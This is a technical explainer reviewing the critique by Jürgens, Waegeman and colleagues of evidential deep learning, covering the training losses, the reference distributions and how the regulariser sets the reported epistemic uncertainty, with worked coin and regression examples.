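# The critique of evidential deep learning by Jürgens, Waegeman and coauthors

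## What evidential deep learning is and what its makers claim for it

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) examines evidential deep learning, a popular way of training neural networks to output both a prediction and an estimate of their uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The paper concludes that this estimate depends largely on how the designer sets up the training, so it doesn't faithfully measure that uncertainty.

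Evidential deep learning (EDL) goes back to Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir's 2018 paper *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class, while an evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a distribution over such probabilities. Its users take the width of that distribution as a sign of how much the network has yet to learn about the input. The main appeal is that EDL takes less computation, since it needs only one network and one run, while the established ways of getting such an estimate involve training several networks or running one network many times. By 2024 the idea had spread from image classification to regression and count data, and Jürgens and colleagues listed sixteen methods in their overview of the most important ones.

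### Two kinds of uncertainty

Predicting the toss of a bent coin involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and no amount of data removes it. Even a person who knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time would guess wrong three times in ten. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, in this case about the coin's bias, and a few hundred practice tosses would shrink it to very little.

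A statement such as "70% heads" is a first-order distribution, a probability distribution over outcomes. It does not represent epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 50/50 for two classes. The classes may overlap at that input, or the network may not have learned enough to classify it, and the output is the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over first-order distributions.

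For a coin, the usual choice is the Beta distribution over the possible values of the bias, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and mean a/(a+b). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every bias is equally plausible. Each observed head adds one to a, and each tail adds one to b. Six heads and two tails give Beta(7,3), while 699 heads and 299 tails give Beta(700,300). Both give heads a probability of 0.7, but the standard deviation is about 0.138 for the first and 0.014 for the second. After eight tosses, any bias between roughly 0.40 and 0.93 is still plausible. After 998 tosses, the range has narrowed to about 0.67 to 0.73. The additional tosses have removed nearly all the epistemic uncertainty with hardly any change in the aleatoric uncertainty.

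In the coin example, the counts come from actual flips. A network that classifies photographs has almost never seen the exact photograph before, so there are no repeated observations to count. EDL still trains the network to output the parameters, as if they came from real counts. The dispute is about whether training can make these invented counts behave like real ones.

### What the network outputs

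For more than two classes, the Beta distribution generalises to the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. Sensoy and colleagues changed little in a standard classifier to produce one. They replaced the softmax, the final step that turns raw outputs into probabilities, with a function that only keeps the outputs from going negative. They call the resulting output for class k its evidence, eₖ, and set the Dirichlet parameter to αₖ = eₖ + 1. The predicted probability of the class is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of all the parameters. In their worked example, a ten-class network outputs evidence of 40 for the first class and 0 for the others. The parameters are then 41 and nine ones, S is 50, and the first class gets a probability of 0.82. If the evidence is 0 for every class, all ten parameters are 1. This gives the uniform Dirichlet, which Sensoy and colleagues describe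 as the "I do not know" state.

Regression needs a different family of distributions because the outcome is a number. The first-order distribution is usually a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ². *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) places a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over μ and σ², and its network has four outputs for each target: γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, the expected noise in the data is β/(α−1), and ν acts as the number of imaginary observations behind the estimate of the mean.

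For counts, such as the number of bicycles hired in an hour, the first-order distribution is a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate, and a Gamma distribution with two parameters describes the uncertainty about the rate. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) puts all three cases into one framework. The families are chosen as much for convenience as on principle. Each second-order family is the conjugate prior of its first-order family, so updating on data gives another distribution in the same family, and the required averages have exact formulas.

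### The two training objectives

Nobody can show the network a correct second-order distribution to imitate. The training data hold inputs and outcomes only, so the objective has to score a distribution over distributions against a single observed outcome. Jürgens and colleagues sort the existing methods by how they do it. Write xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for its observed outcome, Φ for the network's weights, θ for the parameters of a first-order distribution, and L₁ for an ordinary loss such as the negative log-likelihood. Let E stand for the average over θ drawn from the second-order distribution that the network outputs for xᵢ. Training then looks for the Φ that minimises one of two sums over the data:

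Inner loss: Σᵢ L₁( yᵢ, E[ p(y | θ) ] ) + λ R(Φ)

Outer loss: Σᵢ E[ L₁( yᵢ, p(y | θ) ) ] + λ R(Φ)

The inner loss averages the candidate predictions and scores the average, while the outer loss scores each candidate and averages the scores. The order matters in the coin example. If the coin lands heads, the inner log loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.357, for both Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300), because both have a mean of 0.7. The outer log loss is 0.379 for Beta(7,3) and 0.357 for Beta(700,300).

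R(Φ) is the regulariser, and the user chooses its weight λ. The most common regulariser uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare each second-order distribution with a fixed reference, usually the uniform distribution. The penalty increases as the network's output becomes more concentrated.

Ten of the sixteen methods in the overview use the outer loss, and most of those are for classification. Of the six that use the inner loss, five are for regression. Sensoy and colleagues compared one inner loss with two outer ones and chose the outer squared error because, in their experiments, the other two produced excessive evidence and less stable results. They left the theory to later work. Their loss for each class is (y − p̂)² + p̂(1 − p̂)/(S + 1), where p̂ is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the correct class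 and 0 otherwise. The first term is the prediction error and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. Their regulariser pulls the evidence for every class except the correct one towards zero, with a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

Amini and colleagues use the inner loss. They average the normal distributions under a normal-inverse-gamma, which gives a Student's t-distribution, and train the network to maximise the likelihood of the data under it. They could not add a KL penalty because the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma with zero evidence is undefined. Instead, they multiply the size of the error by the total evidence, giving the penalty |y − γ|(2ν + α). For a given error, this penalty grows with the evidence, and it is zero when the prediction is exact.

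*Posterior Network*, by Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), introduced the third influential design. It uses the outer loss with cross-entropy and a reward for spread, which they weighted at only 0.00001 after finding the results fairly insensitive to the weight. Unlike the other designs, it derives the evidence from probability densities. The network maps each input to a point in a small internal space and learns a density there for each class. The evidence for a class is its density at that point times the number of training examples in the class. Because a density must integrate to one, putting more of it near the training data leaves less elsewhere, so an input far from that data should get almost no evidence.

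### Reading off the epistemic uncertainty

Researchers have not agreed on how to turn the network's second-order distribution into a number, but three ways of doing so are common.

The simplest method uses pseudo-counts. It adds up the Dirichlet parameters and treats the total as the amount of data behind the prediction. Sensoy and colleagues divide the number of classes by this total to get an uncertainty between 0 and 1. Beta(7,3) has an uncertainty of 2/10, or 0.2, and Beta(700,300) has an uncertainty of 0.002.

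Mutual information is calculated from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The entropy of the averaged prediction represents the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual candidates represents the aleatoric part. Mutual information is the total minus the aleatoric part, and it is large when the candidates disagree. For Beta(7,3), the total is 0.611 (in natural-log units) and the aleatoric part is 0.564, so the mutual information is 0.047. For Beta(700,300), it is about 0.0005.

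In regression, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the mean, Var(μ) = β/((α−1)ν), which is the expected variance of the noise in the data divided by ν. If a network outputs α = 3, β = 8 and ν = 4, the noise variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1. If ν rises to 400, the epistemic variance falls to 0.01 and the noise variance stays at 4. The measure is therefore meaningful only if training gives ν a meaningful value. Jürgens and colleagues add that α also counts imaginary observations, and they find it unnatural to estimate epistemic uncertainty with ν as the only count.

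### The case for the method

EDL's makers begin by arguing that the alternatives take a lot of computation. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over its weights, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Practitioners approximate it with an ensemble of separately trained networks, or with dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. EDL gets its second-order distribution from a single forward pass through one network, without sampling.

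The early results also looked strong. Sensoy and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. On the letters, their method gave predictions much closer to maximum uncertainty than the Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles they compared it with. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, against 99.4% for the standard network. They also slowly rotated an image of the digit 1. The standard network classified it as a 2 and then a 5 with high confidence, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. Sensoy and colleagues claimed "unprecedented success" in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike the training data.

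Amini and colleagues made the same case for regression. On nine benchmark datasets their network took about 1 millisecond per prediction, against roughly 3 to 4 for dropout and ensembles with five samples each. It matched or beat both on likelihood, though dropout had clearly smaller prediction errors on four of the datasets. They also trained networks on more than 27,000 indoor images to estimate the distance to every pixel. The evidential network's calibration error, which compares stated confidence with how often the truth falls in the stated range, was 0.033, against 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. On outdoor driving scenes its uncertainty rose about as reliably as that of the competing methods, and it had needed no examples of unfamiliar data in training. They found that the estimates were overconfident when λ was zero and inflated when it was too high, and they named the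 tuning of λ as a primary limitation.

A small example from Ulmer and colleagues shows why people found the idea attractive. They trained an evidential network, an ensemble of 50 networks and a dropout model on measurements of three species of iris. For a flower far from all three clusters, the ensemble and the dropout model still leaned towards two of the species, while the evidential network output an almost flat density over all the possibilities.

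Later work extended the claims to active learning, in which a model picks the examples that people label next. Jürgens and colleagues do not dispute the good results on such tasks, but point out that those tasks require only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

The work described so far dates from 2018 to 2023, and researchers have since applied the method to language models. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, used it on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, which tend to become overconfident after further training on small datasets. Plain EDL, they write, is also prone to overconfidence because it encourages excessive evidence, so they added a penalty on large evidence values. The computing overhead was under 2%. MCML's *When to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2025), a summary from the Munich research centre where the group works,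 reports about 70% less overconfidence than with ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy at least as good. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and open-ended text remains difficult. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) applies Dirichlet evidence to language-model systems whose retrieved documents contradict each other.

Most large models are trained without evidential methods, so Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, add a small module to the trained model. It rescales the model's raw outputs, by a different factor for each input, so that they can serve as Dirichlet parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B, the module preserved accuracy and beat the other evidential methods on nearly every measure. The results were less favourable to the second-order idea when the model had to separate familiar reading-comprehension questions from unfamiliar exam questions. Mutual information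 scored 94.5 out of 100, while the same model's highest class probability, a first-order measure, scored 96.8.

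## The authors' test of faithfulness, and what happens without a regulariser

Testing whether a network's epistemic uncertainty is correct requires a reference to compare it with. Jürgens and colleagues start from the purpose of a second-order model, which is to describe the uncertainty of an ordinary first-order predictor. Training that predictor on a different sample of the same size would have given it somewhat different weights, and so a somewhat different prediction for the same input. In their view, the spread of those predictions is the epistemic uncertainty that a second-order model should represent.

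### The reference distribution

Definition 3.1 in their paper makes this exact. Let D be a random training set of N examples, and let θ̂(x; D) be the prediction at input x by the first-order model that minimises the ordinary loss on D. The reference distribution is

q_N(θ | x) = Pr[ θ̂(x; D) = θ ],

which is the probability, or the density, of ending up with the prediction θ at x after training on a random set of size N. A researcher who controls the data source can approximate it by brute force. She draws a fresh training set, trains a network on it, records the prediction at x, and repeats the process with another fresh set. The recorded predictions, a hundred of them for example, form an empirical version of q_N.

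For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the first-order prediction is the observed share of heads. Over many repetitions of eight tosses, that share has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/8), or 0.162. With 998 tosses it is 0.0145. The Beta distributions built from real counts in the earlier coin example had standard deviations of 0.138 and 0.014, so they come close to meeting the test.

The definition is stricter than earlier criteria. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) required only that the reported uncertainty shrink as the sample grows and vanish in the limit, but the reference distribution gives a specific width for every input and sample size.

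That width also depends on the network architecture, the loss function and the optimiser, so two laboratories can get different reference distributions from the same data source. Jürgens and colleagues therefore describe the reference distribution as what one should expect when the first-order and second-order models use compatible choices, such as the same architecture and optimiser, rather than as a ground truth. They call the approach pragmatic and don't expect a definite answer about which representation is right.

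### How good is the standard?

The test's most obvious limitation is that it needs many datasets from the same source. A hospital has one collection of scans and cannot draw a hundred fresh collections. Jürgens and colleagues accept that they can check faithfulness directly only in simulations.

The bootstrap is one partial substitute. It gives random weights to the examples in a single dataset, retrains the model, and uses the resulting variation to approximate the variation between datasets. Jain and Bates (2025) proved in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that the mutual information from this procedure approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the model family contains the truth.

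Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, instead split about 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each, which gave them 500 models. This works without a simulator, but it describes the uncertainty of a model trained on 1% of the data, and few datasets are large enough to divide this way.

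In the same paper, Jiménez and colleagues widen Definition 3.1 by varying the starting weights as well as the dataset. The original definition assumes that training always finds the true minimum, so only the data vary. In practice, training also gives different results from different random starting weights. Jiménez and colleagues found that the starting weights caused most of the variance in both a synthetic problem and the taxi data. Jain and Bates also found that training randomness caused the larger part of the variance.

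A more serious problem is bias. Jürgens and colleagues themselves attribute epistemic uncertainty to the squared bias of an estimate plus its variance, but the spread of the reference distribution reflects only the variance. If a model is too simple or too heavily smoothed, every retrained copy makes nearly the same mistake, so the reference distribution is narrow. A second-order model could then match it perfectly without indicating the error.

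Jiménez and colleagues show that when a network learns both a mean and a noise variance, its estimate of the noise variance is, on average, the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. If the true noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the network estimates a noise variance of 5, so reducible error is counted as irreducible noise. In their synthetic experiment, more data reduced the reference variance even in a region where the predictions stayed far from the truth. They advise users to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

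Even the variance was hard to estimate. With 100 training examples, the reference variance averaged 0.041, against 0.007 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0.003 for an evidential network trained with a regulariser. With 500 examples, the reference and the evidential network both averaged 0.013, but the network's noise estimate was the second worst of the eight methods. Three Bayesian methods overestimated the reference with 100 examples, one by a factor of about two and the others by more than fifty, although Jiménez and colleagues say that existing methods systematically underestimate it. They attribute such high estimates to a failure to learn the underlying distribution.

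The test is also in tension with what three of the five authors wrote in 2022. Bengs and colleagues argued that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth. Learning a distribution from frequencies requires repeated draws from it, but the true probability at a given input is a fixed number, so such draws cannot exist. They concluded that learning at this level appears to be "necessarily Bayesian" and needs a prior, which influences the answer.

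The reference distribution avoids the difficulty because it describes the estimate, which does vary from one dataset to the next. However, it differs from a Bayesian posterior, which describes what to believe after seeing one particular dataset. Suppose the 70% coin lands heads four times out of eight. The posterior under a flat prior is centred on 0.5, while the reference distribution is centred on 0.7. Even an exact Bayesian posterior would then differ from the reference distribution, so comparing widths is fairer than comparing whole distributions. The theorem of Jain and Bates suggests that this disagreement mostly disappears with large samples and a well-specified model.

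These objections matter most when a method comes fairly close to the reference. Without a regulariser, the evidential objectives give results that a Bayesian would also reject. Nearly all published methods include a regulariser, but setting its weight λ to zero shows what the network can learn about its epistemic uncertainty from the data alone.

### Inner loss: many answers with the same score

The inner loss scores only the averaged prediction, so the spread of the candidates affects the loss only if it changes the average. Theorem 3.2 describes when it does. For the Dirichlet and normal-inverse-gamma families, different second-order distributions can give the same averaged prediction, so the loss cannot distinguish them.

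In classification, multiplying every Dirichlet parameter by 100 leaves the averaged probabilities unchanged, which is why Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300) had the same inner loss. The total pseudo-count can therefore take any positive value without changing that loss.

Multi-class logistic regression has a similar redundancy, because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. Statisticians remove it by fixing one weight vector. Jürgens and colleagues point out that this solution can't be used here, because it would fix the epistemic uncertainty in advance.

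In regression the averaged prediction is a Student's t-distribution with centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale β(1 + 1/ν)/α. The network has four outputs, but the t-distribution has only three parameters. Take α = 3 and any γ. The following settings all give six degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 2:

| ν | β | Noise variance, β/(α−1) | Epistemic variance, β/((α−1)ν) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
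| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The three networks make identical predictions and have identical losses on any dataset. One attributes most of its uncertainty to noise and another attributes most of it to ignorance, but no number of observations could show which is right, because the data determine only the total variance, 3. *ELVAE* (2026), a paper on evidential learning in generative models, gives formulas that assign a share of ν/(1+ν) to noise and 1/(1+ν) to ignorance. The epistemic variance can therefore be anything between 0 and 3.

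Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, had already pointed out that the four parameters reduce to three, and Meinert later coauthored the 2024 paper. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports the same degeneracy. This part of the critique is simple algebra and doesn't depend on the reference distribution.

Meinert and Lavin add that α, which the loss can identify in principle, is hard to estimate in practice because it mainly affects the tails of the t-distribution, where there are few observations. They fitted t-distributions to simulated data 200 times for each sample size, and the estimates from small samples were biased.

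For count data, by contrast, averaging Poisson distributions over a Gamma distribution with shape α and rate β gives a different negative binomial distribution for each pair (α, β). The loss can therefore identify both parameters, but they still don't measure ignorance.

Suppose that hourly bicycle hires under identical conditions have a mean of 10 and a variance of 30. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 10 has a variance of 10, so the model has to get the other 20 from uncertainty about the rate. The best fit is a Gamma distribution with α = 5 and β = 0.5, which gives the rate a variance of 20. This variance reflects how much hires vary from hour to hour, so it stays at 20 whether the model has a hundred hours of data or a million. The variance of the reference distribution, by contrast, shrinks as data accumulates. The first-order prediction is the sample mean, so its variance after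 N hours is 30/N, which is 0.3 after 100 hours and 0.003 after 10,000. Jürgens and colleagues therefore call the epistemic uncertainty arbitrary in this case too, since the Gamma distribution that best fits the counts need not resemble the reference distribution.

### Outer loss: certainty always scores best

The outer loss does distinguish between Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300), but it always favours the more concentrated one. The reason is Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, such as the log loss, the average of the losses is at least as large as the loss of the average:

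E[ L₁(y, p(y | θ)) ] ≥ L₁( y, E[p(y | θ)] ).

Take any second-order distribution with some spread, and replace it with a single point at its mean. The left-hand side falls to the value on the right, or at worst stays the same. This holds at every training example, so a network flexible enough to output any second-order distribution can always do at least as well by claiming complete certainty. Theorem 3.3 states the result: among the minimisers of the unregularised outer loss is one that puts a Dirac distribution, with all its mass on one point, at every training input. It generalises a result that Bengs and colleagues had proved for Dirichlet distributions. (The proof is in Appendix E under the heading "Proof of Theorem 3.2", one number too low, and the proof of Theorem 3.4 in Appendix F has the same slip.)

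In the coin example, suppose the network has already learned the right probability, 0.7, and outputs Beta(0.7c, 0.3c), where c is the pseudo-count. The expected log loss is 0.664 at c = 10 and 0.6114 at c = 1000, and it tends to 0.6109 as c goes to infinity. The excess over that limit is roughly 1/(2c), so every increase in c lowers the loss and no finite c minimises it. An optimiser will therefore keep raising the parameters for as long as it runs.

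The sample size does not affect this. Seven heads in ten tosses and 700 in 1,000 give the same average loss for every value of c, so the loss favours complete certainty in both cases. Complete certainty would be right with unlimited data, but not after ten tosses.

For regression the formula is even more direct. Leaving out a constant, the outer log loss for one observation is

½ [ (α/β)(y − γ)² + 1/ν + ln β − ψ(α) ],

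where ψ is the digamma function. The pseudo-count ν appears only in the term 1/ν. Neither y nor the number of examples affects that term. The loss falls as ν rises, whatever the data look like, and the epistemic variance goes to zero.

### The simulations

Theorem 3.3 proves that a fully certain minimiser exists, but not that a real network gets close to it. Jürgens and colleagues tested this in two simulations, both with a single input variable so that they could plot the results.

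In the classification study, the probability of the positive class was θ(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 sin 2πx. The training inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, where θ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The networks were evaluated from 0 to 1, so half of that range had no training data. The curve is simple, but the labels are so noisy that estimating it precisely takes many examples. The authors drew 100 training sets of each size (100, 500 and 1,000 examples) and trained a first-order network on each set to approximate the reference distribution. The evidential networks had the same two hidden layers and 32 neurons, optimiser and 5,000 passes through the data, but they had two outputs instead of one, for the parameters of a Beta distribution.

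With the outer loss, the 95% interval around the mean prediction was very narrow, close to that of a Dirac distribution. The inner loss gave a wider interval in the plotted run, but it still differed substantially from the reference. Jürgens and coauthors warn against reading much into that plot, because another run on the same data could look very different.

To measure the differences, they trained 40 networks on one set of 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights, for up to 15,000 passes. With the outer loss, the two Beta parameters were still growing at the end, as expected from the coin calculation. With the inner loss, the parameters varied widely from run to run. All 40 networks were trained on the same examples, so the differences in reported evidence came from the starting weights and the path of the optimiser.

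The regression study used a test problem from Amini and colleagues, y = x³ plus normal noise with variance 9, for x between −4 and 4. The sample sizes and the 100 resamples were the same as before, but the networks had one hidden layer of 32 neurons. The first-order network had to learn the variance as well as the mean, even though the noise was constant. This made the comparison fairer because the evidential networks also allow the noise to vary.

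The evidential networks' mean predictions closely matched those of the reference model, which shows that they had learned the task, but their epistemic uncertainty was wrong. With the outer loss, the distribution of the mean μ narrowed towards a single point. The distribution of the noise variance σ² had not collapsed by the end of training. The authors suggest this may be because the network learns all its parameters at once and there is perhaps more to gain from concentrating on μ. In 40 repeated runs of up to 10,000 passes, ν rose steadily without a regulariser, and the inner loss again gave very different parameters between runs.

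Both problems are tiny by the standards of modern networks, so the simulations alone cannot establish how a large image classifier behaves. But they show that ordinary training, stopped after a finite number of steps, is enough to produce the failures the theorems describe.

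## How the regulariser sets the reported uncertainty

The regulariser is meant to prevent both failures. Jürgens and colleagues analyse the most popular kind, the KL penalty, summed over all the training inputs:

R(Φ) = Σᵢ KL( p(θ | xᵢ) ‖ uniform )

The divergence is zero for a flat distribution. Minimising it is the same as maximising entropy, so this form covers most of the sixteen methods in the paper's overview.

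For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the outer log loss and the penalty pull in opposite directions:

| Second-order distribution | Outer log loss | KL penalty | Total with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(7,3) | 0.664 | 0.60 | 0.670 |
| Beta(71,31) | 0.616 | 1.68 | 0.633 |
| Beta(700,300) | 0.611 | 2.82 | 0.640 |

Moving from Beta(7,3) to Beta(71,31) lowers the loss by 0.048 and raises the weighted penalty by only 0.011. Moving on to Beta(700,300) lowers the loss by another 0.004 but raises the weighted penalty by another 0.011, so the total goes up. The penalty is infinite for a Dirac distribution, so any positive λ rules out complete certainty.

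### What the "uncertainty budget" limits

Jürgens and colleagues explain the regulariser by rewriting training as a constrained problem. A network that minimises the loss plus λR(Φ) also minimises the loss alone subject to R(Φ) ≤ t, where t is the trained network's own value of R(Φ). A larger λ gives a lower t. They call t an "uncertainty budget" that the network cannot exceed.

The name can be misleading, because R(Φ) measures how far the network's distributions have moved away from flat, so the ceiling limits certainty. A network that reports maximum uncertainty everywhere has R(Φ) = 0 and satisfies the constraint. "Certainty budget" would be a better name. Charpentier and colleagues had already used that phrase in *Natural Posterior Network* for a related quantity, the total evidence that their model spreads over its internal space.

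With the outer loss, the ceiling also determines how much uncertainty the network reports in total. More concentration always lowers that loss, so the minimum lies at the ceiling. Jürgens and colleagues therefore describe the total over the training data as fixed by λ.

In Theorem 3.4, Jürgens, Waegeman and coauthors consider the inner and outer losses with this regulariser. They state that for any data-generating distribution there are a λ ≥ 0 and an input x for which the second-order distribution differs from the reference distribution. They support this by arguing that a small enough λ lets the network report less uncertainty than the reference distribution contains.

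The theorem makes a weak claim, because it requires only one λ that fits badly at one input, and that λ can even be 0. It does not exclude another λ that fits well at every input. In their conference slides, Jürgens and colleagues add that users mostly choose λ by heuristics, which makes a good fit unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### A target without a sample size

A stronger result comes from Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* Their Theorem 5.1 describes the exact distribution that training aims at, assuming unlimited data, a fully flexible model and an optimiser that finds the global minimum. For classification with the outer log loss and a uniform prior, the target at input x is

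Dir( 1 + η(x)/λ ),

where η(x) is the vector of true class probabilities. The number of training examples does not appear.

The derivation is short. Let q be the network's second-order distribution at one input. Up to a constant, the objective there is

λ E[ ln q(θ) ] − Σₖ ηₖ E[ ln θₖ ].

Dividing by λ gives E[ ln q(θ) − Σₖ (ηₖ/λ) ln θₖ ]. The sum is, up to an additive constant, the log density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + ηₖ/λ. The expression is therefore the KL divergence from q to that Dirichlet, plus a constant, and it reaches its minimum only when q is that Dirichlet.

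Shen and colleagues show that several objectives with different motivations reduce to this one, including those of both methods by Charpentier and colleagues. Prior networks, an earlier family of evidential classifiers, set 1/λ directly, usually to 100 or 1,000. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues also leads to a fixed target, but that target has no simple formula. Their method matches this objective only approximately, because Shen and colleagues penalise the whole Dirichlet, whereas the original regulariser first removes the evidence for the correct class.

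Bengs and colleagues argued in 2022 that if λ is too large, the reported uncertainty does not vanish as data accumulate. According to Shen and colleagues, the proof contains an error because it sets the entropy of a Dirac distribution to 0 instead of minus infinity. But Shen and colleagues' own theorem implies a stronger conclusion, that the reported uncertainty does not vanish for any positive λ.

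With λ = 0.01, the target for the 70% coin is Beta(1 + 70, 1 + 30), or Beta(71,31), with a standard deviation of 0.045. The coin also shows that the result does not need unlimited data. If exactly 70% of the tosses are heads, the objective for 10,000 tosses is just 1,000 times the objective for ten, and multiplying an objective by a constant does not move its minimum. The standard deviations compare as follows:

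| Tosses | Outer loss, λ = 0.01 | Bayesian posterior, flat prior | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.131 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 |

At ten tosses, the evidential distribution is about a third as wide as the Bayesian posterior. The two are identical at 100 tosses, and at 10,000 the evidential distribution is about ten times as wide.

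The match at 100 occurs because λ is then 1/N. Bayesian inference includes the prior once, however many tosses follow, whereas the regulariser adds a penalty for every toss. The weight of the prior therefore grows in proportion to the data, and N cancels out. With λ = 1/N, the N penalties add up to a single one and the minimiser is the exact posterior. In effect, the reported uncertainty is that of a posterior based on 1/λ tosses, a number the user chooses before seeing any data.

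Charpentier and colleagues justified their objective for *Posterior Network* in Bayesian terms, as equivalent to variational inference (a standard way to approximate a posterior) with a uniform prior. Their derivation gives each training input its own unknown class probabilities and one observed label, which corresponds to a regulariser weight of λ = 1. In practice they used λ = 0.00001, and minimising the objective alone then pushes the evidence for each input towards the equivalent of 100,000 observations.

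Setting λ = 1/N would solve the problem for one coin, but not for a network. An image classifier may have thousands of training examples similar to one photograph and only a few similar to another, so the two inputs would need different values of λ. With one shared λ, the target has the same total pseudo-count, K + 1/λ for K classes, at every input that the training distribution covers. For ten classes and λ = 0.01, the total is 110, so the pseudo-count measure of uncertainty is 10/110, or 0.09, for both common and rare kinds of photograph. A real network will show some differences between these inputs, but they come from imperfect training or limited flexibility, not from the objective. The theorem does not determine the output for inputs that the training distribution does not cover.

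*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a similar loss of information from a regulariser that acts only on the total evidence. The regulariser prevented overconfidence but left the model unable to express different levels of epistemic uncertainty for different inputs. The paper also criticises the usual KL penalty because it pulls the predicted probabilities towards equality. In the coin example, this pull lowers the predicted chance of heads from 0.696 with λ = 0.01 to 0.57 with λ = 1, where the target is Beta(1.7, 1.3).

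The regulariser also changes the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, measured as the average entropy of the candidate predictions. For the coin, the estimate is 0.609 at λ = 0.01 and 0.545 at λ = 1, while the true value is 0.611. The coin is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from λ, a training setting that should not affect the estimate.

Users still set the weight by hand. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses a final weight of 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 0.01 on the much larger ImageNet. It uses the squared-error loss, so 1/λ does not translate directly into a number of observations there. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that performance on new data is highly sensitive to the weight of the penalty on evidence for wrong classes, but also describes that penalty as essential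 for good uncertainty estimates.

### The inner loss and regression

Shen and colleagues' theorem does not cover the inner loss, where the regulariser has a different role. Jürgens and colleagues point out that for the Dirichlet and normal-inverse-gamma families, minimising the loss doesn't conflict with minimising the penalty, so one can choose the solution with the smallest penalty among those that minimise the loss.

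The regulariser makes the answer unique, but the amount of data still doesn't affect its width. Among all Beta distributions with a mean of 0.7, the one closest to uniform is about Beta(1.97, 0.84), with a standard deviation of 0.23. A flexible network trained with the inner loss and a very small λ would arrive at this distribution after ten tosses or ten million. For counts, the loss and the regulariser conflict because each Gamma distribution gives different predictions, so the regulariser worsens the fit to the data.

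In regression, the mean and variance have no upper limit, so no uniform distribution over them exists. Jürgens and colleagues therefore reward entropy directly. With the outer loss, the only terms that contain the pseudo-count ν are then 1/(2ν) from the loss and (λ/2) ln ν from the regulariser, and their sum is smallest at ν = 1/λ. If λ = 0.01, ν is 100 and the epistemic variance is one hundredth of the estimated noise variance, whatever the sample size.

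### What happens in trained networks

Jürgens and colleagues repeated both of their simulations with the entropy regulariser at λ = 0.01. In classification with the outer loss, at all three sample sizes, the intervals widened but still differed substantially from the reference distribution, especially in the half of the input range without training data. In regression, the regulariser did not improve the estimate of epistemic uncertainty either, although the mean predictions remained accurate.

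They also tried six values of λ in the classification task: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. At 100 evenly spaced inputs they computed the Wasserstein-1 distance to the reference distribution, the average distance probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distances were relatively high both inside and outside the training range, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference to the pattern.

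The Wasserstein distance is an imprecise measure of width, though, because it also depends on where the distributions are centred. An evidential network centres its distribution on an estimate from one training set, while the reference is centred on the average over many. Suppose that both distributions are bell-shaped and that the network's centre follows the reference distribution across training sets. A network with exactly the right width would still be 0.80 reference standard deviations away on average, and a completely certain network would be 1.13 away. The experiment therefore shows that none of the six values gave a close match overall, but it is weaker evidence that none gave roughly the right width.

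The regulariser made training more stable. Over the 40 repeated runs on one classification dataset, the Beta parameters grew much more slowly under the outer loss than they did without the regulariser, and under the inner loss they varied much less from run to run. But the runs can agree and still be wrong, because a shared penalty can pull them all to the same arbitrary level.

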